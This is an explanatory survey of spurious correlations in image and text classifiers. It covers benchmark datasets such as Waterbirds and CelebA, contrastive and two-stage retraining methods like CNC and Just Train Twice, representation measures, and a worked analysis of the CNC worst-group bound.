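# Contrastive and other second-stage training for classifiers that rely on spurious correlations

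## The problem, the test datasets and the basic tools

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the class label that holds in most of the training data but doesn't determine the label. A classifier that relies on such a feature can score well overall and still fail on examples where the link breaks. Since about 2019, researchers have developed methods that retrain all or part of such a classifier so that it also works on those examples. Much of this research uses Waterbirds, a small image dataset in which the problem is easy to measure.

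### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) from landbirds. The background shows either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest), and in the training set 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the exact counts. The last column below shows how an ordinarily trained network performed in *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the contrastive method CNC. The breakdown by group comes from the paper's conference slides.

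| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of a background-only rule | Test accuracy of a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% | 80.4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 0% | 62.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% | 95.0% |

A rule that uses only the background, answering "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) and wrong on the other 240. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so the same rule scores exactly 50%.

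The trained network is better than this rule, since it gets most of the exceptions right. But it misclassifies more than a third of the waterbirds on land, despite a reported average accuracy of 97.3%. The average is that high partly because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set, so waterbirds on land count for only 1.2% of the total. The average is about 87% if each group is weighted by its share of the test set instead.

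Waterbirds is artificial, but the pattern also occurs in practice. The slides of Zhang and colleagues cite a chest X-ray classifier for collapsed lung that had an AUC (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) of 0.94 on patients with a chest drain and 0.77 on those without. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the classifier did worse on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis matters most.

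### Groups, losses and ordinary training

Each example has an input $x$, a class label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, which in Waterbirds is the background. A group $g = (y, a)$ contains all examples with class $y$ and attribute value $a$. The usual link between attribute and class holds in majority groups but not in minority groups. In Waterbirds the minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

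Let $f$ be the classifier and $\ell$ a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. If $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$, the loss of that group is

$$L_g(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big].$$

Writing $\alpha_g$ for the group's share of the data, the average loss and the worst-group loss are

$$L_{\text{avg}}(f) = \sum_g \alpha_g\, L_g(f), \qquad L_{\text{wg}}(f) = \max_g\, L_g(f).$$

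Worst-group accuracy is the corresponding measure for correct answers, where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the class that $f$ predicts:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{wg}}(f) = \min_g\, \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\hat{y}(x) = y\big].$$

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\; \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f_\theta(x_n), y_n)}{n}.$$

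The shares $\alpha_g$ explain much of what goes wrong. In Waterbirds, lowering the loss on landbirds on land by one unit lowers the average loss by 0.73, while the same reduction on waterbirds on land lowers it by only 0.012.

ERM usually fits the 56 exceptions in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, but its worst-group accuracy on test images was only 60.0%. The network had presumably memorised the rare images without learning much that carries over to new ones. When they added a strong penalty on the size of the weights, so that the network could no longer fit every training image, worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing, while average test accuracy stayed at 95.7%.

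These baselines depend heavily on training settings. Across papers, the worst-group accuracy of ERM on Waterbirds ranges from about 60% to 76.8% (*ExMap*), so a method's gain over ERM is hard to interpret unless the baseline accuracy is also reported.

### Why simple cues come first

A classification network consists of an encoder and a linear classifier. The encoder $f_{\text{enc}}$ turns the input $x$ into a vector $z = f_{\text{enc}}(x)$, called the representation, which has 2,048 entries in a ResNet-50. The classifier computes one score per class, $Wz + b$, and the highest score gives the prediction. The network can therefore rely on the background because the encoder fails to represent the bird or because the classifier puts too much weight on the entries that represent the background. Second-stage methods differ in which part they retrain.

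Early in training, the network relies mainly on the background. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM after a single pass through Waterbirds, the network already had 93.8% average test accuracy, but only 6.7% on its worst group. Researchers call this preference for easy features simplicity bias. In an influential demonstration, Shah and colleagues (2020) joined a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST and a picture of a car or truck from CIFAR into a single image. Each half alone predicted the label perfectly. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that every network Shah and colleagues trained based its predictions entirely on the digit, and that swapping the vehicle had no effect.

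That result concerns what the predictions depend on, but the encoder may also capture features that the predictions don't use. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, repeated the test with the digit agreeing with the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of training images. At 100%, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. At 99% and 95%, a simple classifier fitted to the encoder's output recovered the harder feature, the vehicle, almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* isolates the dominant components of what networks have learned and also finds that they generally do learn the vehicle.

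Recent theory helps explain why networks learn spurious features first. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study inputs made of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither value alone is informative. The third value equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, so a network can use it as a shortcut. They prove that a two-layer network learns this third value first, and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies the majority examples, where the third value matches the label, correctly and by a wide margin, those examples contribute little training signal and learning of the true rule stalls. As $d$ grows, majority accuracy approaches 100% and minority accuracy approaches 0%, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.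 The proof needs $\lambda$ to shrink towards zero as $d$ grows. For a fixed $\lambda$, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a different simplified model and also proves that the spurious feature grows faster at the start if it is frequent and strong enough relative to the real one.

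The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression: the learner prefers the model $p$ with the smallest total cost

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the number of bits lost per example through imperfect prediction. A background rule has a small $L$ and a larger $D$; a rule about birds has the reverse. Setting the two totals equal gives the amount of data at which the better rule starts to pay:

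$$N^* = \frac{L(p_{\text{bird}}) - L(p_{\text{background}})}{D(p_{\text{background}}) - D(p_{\text{bird}})}.$$

In Waterbirds, knowing the background leaves about 0.24 bits of uncertainty about each image's label, or roughly 1,170 bits over the whole training set. A perfect bird rule gives a shorter total description only if describing it takes fewer than 1,170 bits more than describing the background rule. That is not much for telling gulls from sparrows, though a network already trained on other photographs starts with much of the description. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured digits switched features in the order the theory predicts. However, more data does not guarantee that a network learns the right features, because with enough data the model with the shortest total description may be one that exploits complicated cues specific to the training environments.

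### The other standard datasets

CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the class is hair colour, blond or not, and the spurious attribute is gender. Its 162,770 training images contain 71,629 women and 66,874 men who are not blond, 22,880 blonde women, and only 1,387 blond men. Unlike in Waterbirds, the correlation runs in one direction only, since 98% of the men are not blond but only 24% of the women are blonde. A rule that labelled every woman blonde and every man not blond would score 55%, worse than always answering "not blond" (85%), so a network that fails on blond men is combining gender with hair colour. The test set has only 180 blond men. Sagawa and colleagues report an ERM result of 47.8% on that group, with a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so a lead of one or two points on CelebA is weak evidence that one method beats another.

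Colored MNIST is the most extreme of the four. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, the classes are five pairs of handwritten digits (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), each with its own colour, and 99.5% of training images have the colour of their class. The other 240 or so images are spread over 20 minority groups, about a dozen in each. Test images have random colours. On them, ERM has an average accuracy of 20.1%, almost exactly what classifying by colour alone would get with five classes, and a worst-group accuracy of 0.0%. Other papers use the same name for easier versions, such as the two-class version in *ExMap*, where colour matches class in 99% of training images, and their results are not comparable.

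CivilComments-WILDS is a text dataset for classifying online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attribute is a mention of one of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black or White. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that the dataset has 447,998 comments, with 60% used for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark that includes it, takes the training and test comments from different articles. It scores a classifier by its lowest accuracy on any of 16 groups, where each group is the toxic or non-toxic comments that mention one identity. The groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. In the training set, the share of toxic comments ranges from 9.1% for comments that mention Christians to 31.4% for those that mention Black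 people. Toxic comments are the rarer class for every identity, so a low score may reflect that imbalance as much as any reliance on identity words.

The ERM results below come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Training examples | Groups | ERM average accuracy | ERM worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 4 | 97.3% | 62.6% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 4 | 94.9% | 47.7% |
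| Colored MNIST | about 48,000 | 25 | 20.1% | 0.0% |
| CivilComments-WILDS | about 269,000 | 16, overlapping | 92.1% | 58.6% |

### Contrastive learning

ERM trains a network using the loss on its final predictions, whereas contrastive learning trains the encoder directly by comparing its representations of different examples. Each comparison involves a reference example, called the anchor. Training moves the anchor's representation closer to those of some examples, called positives, and further from those of others, called negatives. When class labels are available, the positives are normally from the anchor's class and the negatives from other classes.

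The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For vectors rescaled to length 1, cosine similarity is the dot product $z_i \cdot z_j$.

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, gave the version of the loss on which the later work builds. They take a batch of labelled images and make two randomly altered copies of each, for example by cropping. For an anchor $i$ and one of its positives $p$, the loss uses the ratio

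$$q_{ip} = \frac{e^{\,z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{k \in A(i)} e^{\,z_i \cdot z_k/\tau}},$$

and the loss for that anchor is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log q_{ip}.$$

Each image in the batch is the anchor once, and the total loss is the sum of all the $\mathcal{L}_i$. The set $P(i)$ contains the anchor's positives, which are all other images with the same label. The set $A(i)$ contains everything in the batch except the anchor, so it includes both positives and negatives. The numerator of $q_{ip}$ grows as the anchor and the positive become more similar. Dividing by the sum over $A(i)$ gives that positive's share of the anchor's total similarity, a number between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm is large when this share is small. The factor $1/|P(i)|$ averages over the positives, so that an anchor from a common class does not get more weight just because it has more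 positives.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. Suppose an anchor has one positive at similarity 0.6 and two negatives at 0.5 and −0.2. With $\tau = 1$, their shares are 42%, 38% and 19%. With $\tau = 0.1$, they are 73%, 27% and almost 0%. Khosla and colleagues show that each negative pushes on the anchor in proportion to its share, so at a low temperature nearly all of the push comes from hard negatives, those the model currently places close to the anchor.

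They apply the loss to the output of a small extra network on top of the encoder. After contrastive training, they discard this network, freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier to its representations.

The formula does not refer to groups and does not remove a shortcut on its own. In Waterbirds, about 95% of the positives for a waterbird on water also have a water background, and about 95% of the negatives have a land background. An encoder that represents only the background would therefore satisfy most of these comparisons. To make the background useless, the pairs have to be chosen differently, which requires some information about the groups.

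### How much a method knows about the groups

In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) sort existing methods by the group labels they need. The most demanding methods need a group label for every training example. The standard one is Group DRO, which directly minimises the worst-group loss. Such labels are expensive, and they are impossible to supply when nobody has identified the spurious attribute.

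Other methods, including CNC and *Just Train Twice* (2021), need group labels only for the validation set, the smaller set held back from training. Both use these labels to choose settings such as the learning rate or the stopping point. *Just Train Twice* trains a second model with extra copies of the examples the first one got wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues go further and fit a new final layer on held-out data in which the groups are balanced. Validation labels alone can cover many examples from a rare group. The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it to compare methods under stable settings, and they expect tuning to be harder and noisier when the validation set is as skewed as the training data.

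A few methods use no group labels at all. *ExMap* groups images by clustering heatmaps that show which pixels influenced the first model's prediction. Doing without group labels can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy. In *ExMap*'s comparison, *Just Train Twice* reaches a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA when group labels in the validation set guide the choice of settings. Without them, it drops to 62.5% on Waterbirds, well below ERM, and 40.6% on CelebA, slightly below ERM. Much of its apparent robustness thus depends on a few hundred labelled exceptions in the validation set.

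### The two-stage recipe

Most methods that lack training group labels train in two stages. The first stage trains a classifier by ERM, often with early stopping or a strong weight penalty, so that it relies on the spurious attribute and does not memorise the examples that break the correlation. The method then uses this classifier's mistakes, predictions or representations to guess each training example's group. The second stage trains again using that guess. *Just Train Twice* repeats the likely minority examples, while CNC uses the first model's predictions to choose positives and negatives. Last-layer retraining is a variant that needs less compute. It skips the guess, keeps the first-stage encoder fixed and fits only a new linear classifier, usually on a small group-balanced set.

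## Measuring how far a representation depends on the spurious attribute

Low worst-group accuracy can come from the encoder or the final linear classifier, and the accuracy alone doesn't show which, so researchers also measure the representation itself. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance between groups of the same class, called the alignment loss, and how much information the representation carries about the class and about the spurious attribute. They also prove a theorem linking a low alignment loss to a small gap between the worst group and its class as a whole.

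### Alignment loss

Take two groups with the same class but different attribute values, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and let $G$ and $G'$ be the sets of examples from each. The alignment loss is the average distance between the representation of an example from one set and that of an example from the other:

$$L_{\text{align}}(g, g') = \frac{1}{|G|\,|G'|}\sum_{x \in G}\;\sum_{x' \in G'} \lVert f_{\text{enc}}(x) - f_{\text{enc}}(x')\rVert.$$

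The double bars denote Euclidean distance. In the Waterbirds training set, the average for waterbirds covers 1,057 × 56 = 59,192 pairs. If a class has more than two groups, its alignment loss $L_{\text{align}}(y)$ is the largest value for any pair of groups.

A low value means the encoder places waterbirds close together whatever their background. But the loss includes variation within each group. Suppose the representations are points on a line, and both groups have one example at 0 and one at 2. The groups are identical, yet the four distances between them are 0, 2, 2 and 0, so the alignment loss is 1. The average distance between examples of the same group is therefore a useful baseline for the alignment loss.

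### Information about the class and the attribute

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if the two are independent. To estimate it, Zhang and colleagues fit a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, to predict the class from the representation. Researchers call a classifier used in this way a probe. The estimate is

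$$\hat{I}(Y;Z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{y} p(y \mid z_i)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid z_i)}{p(y)},$$

where $p(y \mid z_i)$ is the probability that the probe gives to class $y$ for example $i$, and $p(y)$ is the share of examples in that class. A second probe, which predicts the attribute, gives $\hat{I}(A;Z)$ in the same way.

In the Waterbirds test set, half the images have a water background. If the background probe assigns water a probability of 50% on every image, the estimate is 0. If it assigns 90% to one background or the other on every image, the estimate is 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and if it always assigns 100%, the estimate is 0.69, its maximum. For the class, the maximum estimate is 0.53 nats, because only 22% of the test images show waterbirds.

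These estimates can be too low because a linear probe misses information that the encoder stores nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses the difference between information being present and being linearly decodable. The estimates can also be too high because Zhang and colleagues fit and evaluate the probe on the same 5,794 test images, and a probe with 2,048 inputs can fit some chance patterns in a set of that size.

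A probe can also be misleading if class and attribute are correlated in its own data. In the CelebA training set, even a representation of hair colour alone would carry about 0.06 nats of information about gender. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) demonstrates a related effect with artificial 256-dimensional data, in which a target and a nuisance attribute have separate directions. Raising the share of training examples in which the two agreed from 50% to 90% increased a score for the target probes' sensitivity to the nuisance from about 0 to about 0.75. A probe for the background should therefore use data in which each class has an even mix of backgrounds, as in the Waterbirds test set.

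### What happens as the correlation gets stronger

Zhang and colleagues tested both measures on Colored MNIST. They trained a small network by ERM several times, each time raising the fraction of training digits that have the colour associated with their class. At a fraction of 0.2, which with five colours means that colour and class are uncorrelated, the representations clustered by digit class. At 0.95 they clustered by colour, even though the network was trained only to predict class.

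As the correlation grew, worst-group accuracy and class information fell, while the alignment loss and attribute information rose. Across training epochs, accuracy was especially low when attribute information exceeded class information, even if class information was still high. *Just Train Twice* had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM under strong correlations, and its representations carried much more information about class than about colour. When 99.9% of the digits had the colour associated with their class, only CNC still produced representations with more class information than attribute information.

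This experiment varies only the strength of the correlation, and everything else changes with it, so it doesn't show that lowering the alignment loss would raise accuracy. The evidence is weaker when the dataset stays fixed and only the training method changes. In the paper's comparison of four ways to choose contrastive pairs on Waterbirds, attribute information correctly ordered the models by worst-group accuracy, but the alignment loss swapped two of them. On CelebA both measures swapped two models, though the accuracy of one of those models varied widely between runs.

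### The bound on worst-group loss

Theorem 3.1 of the CNC paper gives a reason to expect a connection. It concerns a single class $y$ and compares $L_{\text{wg}}(y)$, the loss of the worst group in that class, with $L_{\text{avg}}(y)$, the average loss over the class. It makes three assumptions:

- The weight matrix $W$ of the final classifier stretches no vector by more than a factor of $B$.
- The loss is Lipschitz with constant $C_1$, which means that when the class scores move by some distance, the loss changes by at most $C_1$ times that distance.
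- The loss always lies between 0 and $C_2$.

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. It satisfies the second assumption with $C_1 = \sqrt{2}$, but satisfies the third only if the scores cannot become extreme.

Let $k$ be the number of groups in the class and $n_g$ the number of training examples in group $g$. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

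$$L_{\text{wg}}(y) - L_{\text{avg}}(y) \;\le\; B\,C_1\,L_{\text{align}}(y) \;+\; \max_{g}\, C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\delta)}{n_g}}.$$

The proof starts with two examples of class $y$ from different groups, with representations $z$ and $z'$. Since the loss is Lipschitz and $W$ stretches distances by at most $B$,

$$|\ell(Wz, y) - \ell(Wz', y)| \;\le\; C_1\lVert Wz - Wz'\rVert \;\le\; B\,C_1\lVert z - z'\rVert.$$

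The next step extends this from two examples to two groups. The average loss of $G$ stays the same if each of its examples appears once for every example of $G'$, and vice versa. The difference between the two average losses is therefore also the average difference over all pairs. Applying the inequality to every pair gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x \in G}\ell(Wz, y) - \frac{1}{|G'|}\sum_{x' \in G'}\ell(Wz', y)\right| \;\le\; B\,C_1\,L_{\text{align}}(g, g').$$

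The result so far applies only to the examples at hand. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $n$ independent, bounded values is likely to be from the true average. Zhang and colleagues use it to get a term of $C_2\sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)/n_g}$ for each group. Comparing two groups adds two such terms, and their sum is at most twice the term for the smaller group, or $C_2\sqrt{8\log(k/\delta)/n_g}$.

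Because $L_{\text{avg}}(y)$ is a weighted average of the group losses, the gap between the worst group's loss and this average is at most the gap between the worst and best groups' losses. The previous steps bounded the second gap, so the same bound holds for the first, which completes the proof.

### How loose the sampling term is

The table shows the sampling term for $\delta = 0.05$, that is, for 95% confidence.

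| Group | Examples | Sampling term |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, a typical minority group | 12 | $1.75\,C_2$ |
| Waterbirds on land, training set | 56 | $0.73\,C_2$ |
| Waterbirds on land, validation set | 133 | $0.47\,C_2$ |
| Waterbirds on land, test set | 642 | $0.21\,C_2$ |
| CelebA blond men, training set | 1,387 | $0.15\,C_2$ |

The gap cannot exceed $C_2$, because all losses lie between 0 and $C_2$, so the theorem adds no information for Colored MNIST. For the 56 waterbirds on land, the sampling term is 73% of $C_2$ before the alignment loss is added. If the network never gives the correct class a probability below 1%, $C_2$ is 4.6 and the sampling term is 3.3, whereas guessing 50:50 on every image gives a loss of 0.69. Reducing the sampling term to $0.1\,C_2$ would require about 2,950 examples in the smallest group.

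Some of this looseness comes from rounding up in the proof. Using the sharpest form of Hoeffding's inequality and the actual sizes of both waterbird groups reduces $0.73\,C_2$ to $0.24\,C_2$.

The proof also has a gap, because Zhang and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to the training set, and the inequality requires a network chosen independently of the examples. A network that has memorised its training images, like the ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues, can have very low losses on them and still fail on new ones. The argument is sound if the alignment loss is computed on held-out images, and Zhang and colleagues compute their reported measures on test data.

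A corollary extends the bound from one class to all of them. If $q_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest class, then

$$L_{\text{wg}} \;\le\; \frac{L_{\text{avg}}}{q_{\min}} + B\,C_1\max_y L_{\text{align}}(y) + \max_g C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(K/\delta)}{n_g}},$$

where $K$ is the total number of groups. The factor $1/q_{\min}$ is necessary because a low average loss can hide a high loss on a rare class. With ten equally common classes, a loss of 1 on one class and 0 on the others gives an average of only 0.1. In Waterbirds, waterbirds are 23% of the training images, so the factor is 4.3. In CelebA, where 15% of people are blond, it is 6.7.

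### What the bound leaves out

Even with unlimited data, the bound applies to loss, not accuracy. Suppose a network trained on a two-class task gives the correct class a probability of 51% on every image in one group and 49% on every image in another. The two groups' losses are nearly equal, at 0.67 and 0.71, but their accuracies are 100% and 0%.

The bound also limits only the gap between the worst group's loss and the average loss. An encoder that maps every image to the same point has an alignment loss of zero and no gap within any class, but the classifier on top gives every image the same prediction. A low alignment loss is useful only if the average loss is also low.

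Computing the alignment loss requires true group labels, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. CNC uses inferred groups instead, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to the distances CNC reduces.

A more basic problem is that the alignment loss depends on the scale of the representation. If every representation shrinks to a tenth of its length and the weights in $W$ grow tenfold, then

$$(10W)\left(\tfrac{1}{10}z\right) = Wz,$$

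so every score and every prediction stays the same. The alignment loss falls by 90%. The bound itself doesn't change, because $B$ grows tenfold, but the alignment loss on its own can't tell which of two networks is more robust. Rescaling all representations to length 1 before measuring removes this particular problem.

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) make the same point in *BiasFlow* about a related measure, the squared distance between the average representations of two groups in a class. Their CelebA results show that such distances can be misleading in practice. A network trained with Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network finds hard, had a distance of 0.298, compared with 0.090 for ERM, yet its worst-group accuracy was higher, at 58.7% against 43.9%. Group DRO had a distance of 0.074, only slightly below ERM's, but a worst-group accuracy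 of 86.3%.

A large distance is harmless if the classifier ignores the direction in which the groups differ. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, analyse this in a model where representations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Let $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ be the average shift in the representation when the attribute changes and the class stays the same, and $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ the average shift when the class changes and the attribute stays the same. For a classifier with weight vector $\beta$, their formula for the error on the worst group simplifies to

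$$\text{error} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta\cdot\Delta_{\text{spur}} - \beta\cdot\Delta_{\text{core}}}{2\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma\,\beta}}\right),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The denominator is twice the standard deviation of the classifier's score. If changing the class moves the score by three standard deviations and changing the background doesn't move it, the error is 6.7%. If the background moves it by two standard deviations, the error is 30.9%. Only the part of each shift that lies along $\beta$ matters, and shrinking the representation while enlarging $\beta$ leaves the result unchanged.

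### Minimising the alignment loss directly

If the alignment loss were the main cause of poor worst-group accuracy, minimising it directly should work at least as well as contrastive training. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the contrastive loss in CNC with the average distance between same-class examples from different inferred groups, keeping everything else the same. The table gives their results as printed, with the last three columns in units of 0.1, so 6.02 means 0.602.

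| Dataset and method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Alignment loss | Class information | Attribute information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CNC | 90.9% | 88.5% | 6.02 | 3.56 | 0.02 |
| Waterbirds, direct alignment | 82.3% | 88.9% | 2.16 | 2.52 | 3.27 |
| CelebA, CNC | 89.9% | 88.8% | 3.00 | 2.44 | 1.45 |
| CelebA, direct alignment | 82.3% | 85.9% | 2.59 | 2.00 | 1.59 |

In the text, the authors write that CNC is better on both accuracies, but in the Waterbirds rows direct alignment has a slightly higher worst-group accuracy. The printed figures for direct alignment can't be right, because an average over groups can't be lower than the accuracy on the worst group. The paper probably swaps the two accuracy columns in the direct alignment rows. Direct alignment would then have a worst-group accuracy of 82.3% on both datasets, about six points below CNC, which fits the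 text.

Under either reading, cutting the alignment loss on Waterbirds by 64% brought little or no benefit. The representation also carried far more information about the background than it did with CNC, 0.327 nats compared with 0.002. A probe would produce the first figure if it were about 88% sure of the background on every image, and the second if it were about 53% sure, which is close to chance.

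The groups can be closer together while the background is easier to decode, probably because an encoder can reduce distances by packing all its representations more tightly, including those of different classes. A probe can compensate by using larger weights. The fall in class information from 3.56 to 2.52 also suggests that the classes moved closer together. Hazy Research (2022), a Stanford group, describes contrastive learning as a combination of alignment, which gives positives the same representation, and uniformity, which spreads examples out. Direct alignment includes only the first. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute CNC's advantage to its negatives, which push apart examples of different classes with similar spurious features.

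### Choosing a measure

Attribute information is the better of the two measures of whether an encoder still represents the background, provided that the probe's data are balanced. But a network may represent an attribute without using it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that linear probes trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) accurately read a quantity from a small transformer, but found directions other than those the network used. Sampling noise contributes to this, because even an unused direction has some correlation with the target by chance.

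To test whether the existing classifier uses an attribute, researchers can remove the attribute's direction from the representation, keep the classifier fixed and measure how accuracy changes in each group. Deng and colleagues compute this direction as the difference between the average representations for the two attribute values, but warn that it also includes class differences. In CelebA, for example, the direction between men and women partly reflects hair colour, which is the class. Computing the direction within each class avoids this problem.

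Retraining only the final layer can test whether the encoder still supports the shortcut. Deng and colleagues froze the encoder of a Group DRO network trained on CelebA and fitted a new classifier on the ordinary, biased training data. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 40.7%, almost the same as with an ERM encoder (40.0%). A probe could still identify gender with 92.5% accuracy. These results show that high worst-group accuracy can coexist with an encoder that readily supports the shortcut. They don't prove that the original classifier used gender, and differences in how the two classifiers were trained may explain part of the drop.

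With an added penalty on the distance between group averages, the new classifier reached 64.1% and the gender probe's accuracy fell to 72.2%. Always answering "woman" would score about 58% on data with the training set's proportions, so some information about gender remained even though the group averages were nearly the same. Two groups can have the same average and still differ in their spread or shape.

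The alignment loss is most useful for tracking one network during training, with representations rescaled to length 1 and class accuracy reported alongside. Even then, the network may not depend on the spurious attribute. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped a Waterbirds test of spurious correlation because its three pretrained image models, DinoV2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to have learned the link between bird and background.

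## Using the first model to infer the groups

Measuring the dependence takes group labels. When the training set has none, most two-stage methods estimate them from the first ERM model.

### Why the errors point to minority groups

A network that relies on the background misclassifies waterbirds on land, so the examples it gets wrong are ones that break the correlation. This works only if the network learns the spurious attribute before the class. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) used a version of Colored MNIST to test when that happens. In 99% of the training images, the digit had its associated colour. Networks trained to recognise the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. When they reversed the task, making colour the class and the digit the spurious attribute, accuracy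 was 99.97% after training on biased data and 100% after training on unbiased data. The correlation was equally strong in both tasks, but colour is easier to learn than shape.

The training losses differed too. When the spurious attribute was easier to learn, the loss on majority examples soon fell to almost zero. The loss on minority examples rose at first and started to fall only once the majority loss was near zero. During that period, most of the examples the network misclassifies are minority examples. Later the network memorises these as well, so its errors can no longer be used to find them. The ResNet-50 trained by Sagawa and colleagues, for example, classified every training image correctly.

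### Keeping the first model from memorising

The usual remedies are to stop training early or add a strong weight penalty (weight decay). For CNC, Zhang and colleagues trained the first model for only 5 epochs (passes through the data) on Colored MNIST and 2 on CivilComments-WILDS. On Waterbirds they trained for the full 300 epochs but set weight decay to 1.0, a thousand times the value in their second stage.

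They choose the candidate first model with the largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which reverses the normal aim of model selection. The heavily penalised network of Sagawa and colleagues has a gap of 74 points on test images, whereas their memorising network, with a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, can't have a gap above 40 points. The rule would favour the penalised network, which is a worse classifier but whose predictions better indicate the background.

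The results depend heavily on when the first model stops training. In *Just Train Twice* (JTT), final worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was high when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and lower when it trained for less or more time. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) report in *Discovering Environments with XRM* that the best result from earlier group-inference methods on Waterbirds was 79% with exact early stopping and 68% without it. They object that finding the right stopping point requires a validation set with group labels, which these methods are supposed to infer.

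The validation set can be small, however. JTT kept a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% on Waterbirds when tuned on a tenth of the validation set, or 119 images. With a twentieth, accuracy fell to 76.0%.

### Predictions and clusters as attribute labels

The simplest approach uses the first model's class prediction as the attribute. If the model predicts "waterbird", the method records a water background. It therefore places a landbird misclassified as a waterbird in the group of landbirds on water.

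CNC can also use cluster labels in place of the first model's ordinary predictions. Zhang and colleagues compress the model's representations to two dimensions, divide them into as many clusters as there are classes, and match clusters to classes to maximize training accuracy. They used these labels for all four datasets because the final worst-group accuracy on the validation set was at least as high as with ordinary predictions.

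CNC took this idea from GEORGE, a method introduced in *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020). GEORGE clusters the representations within each class and then runs Group DRO with the clusters as groups. Its premise is that a network can't treat two groups differently if their representations have the same distribution, so a large accuracy gap implies that the groups are at least partly separable.

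Standard clustering often missed small groups, which tend to be the ones that matter, so GEORGE splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and discards the spurious ones. It chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares an example's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. This procedure uses no group labels, even for validation.

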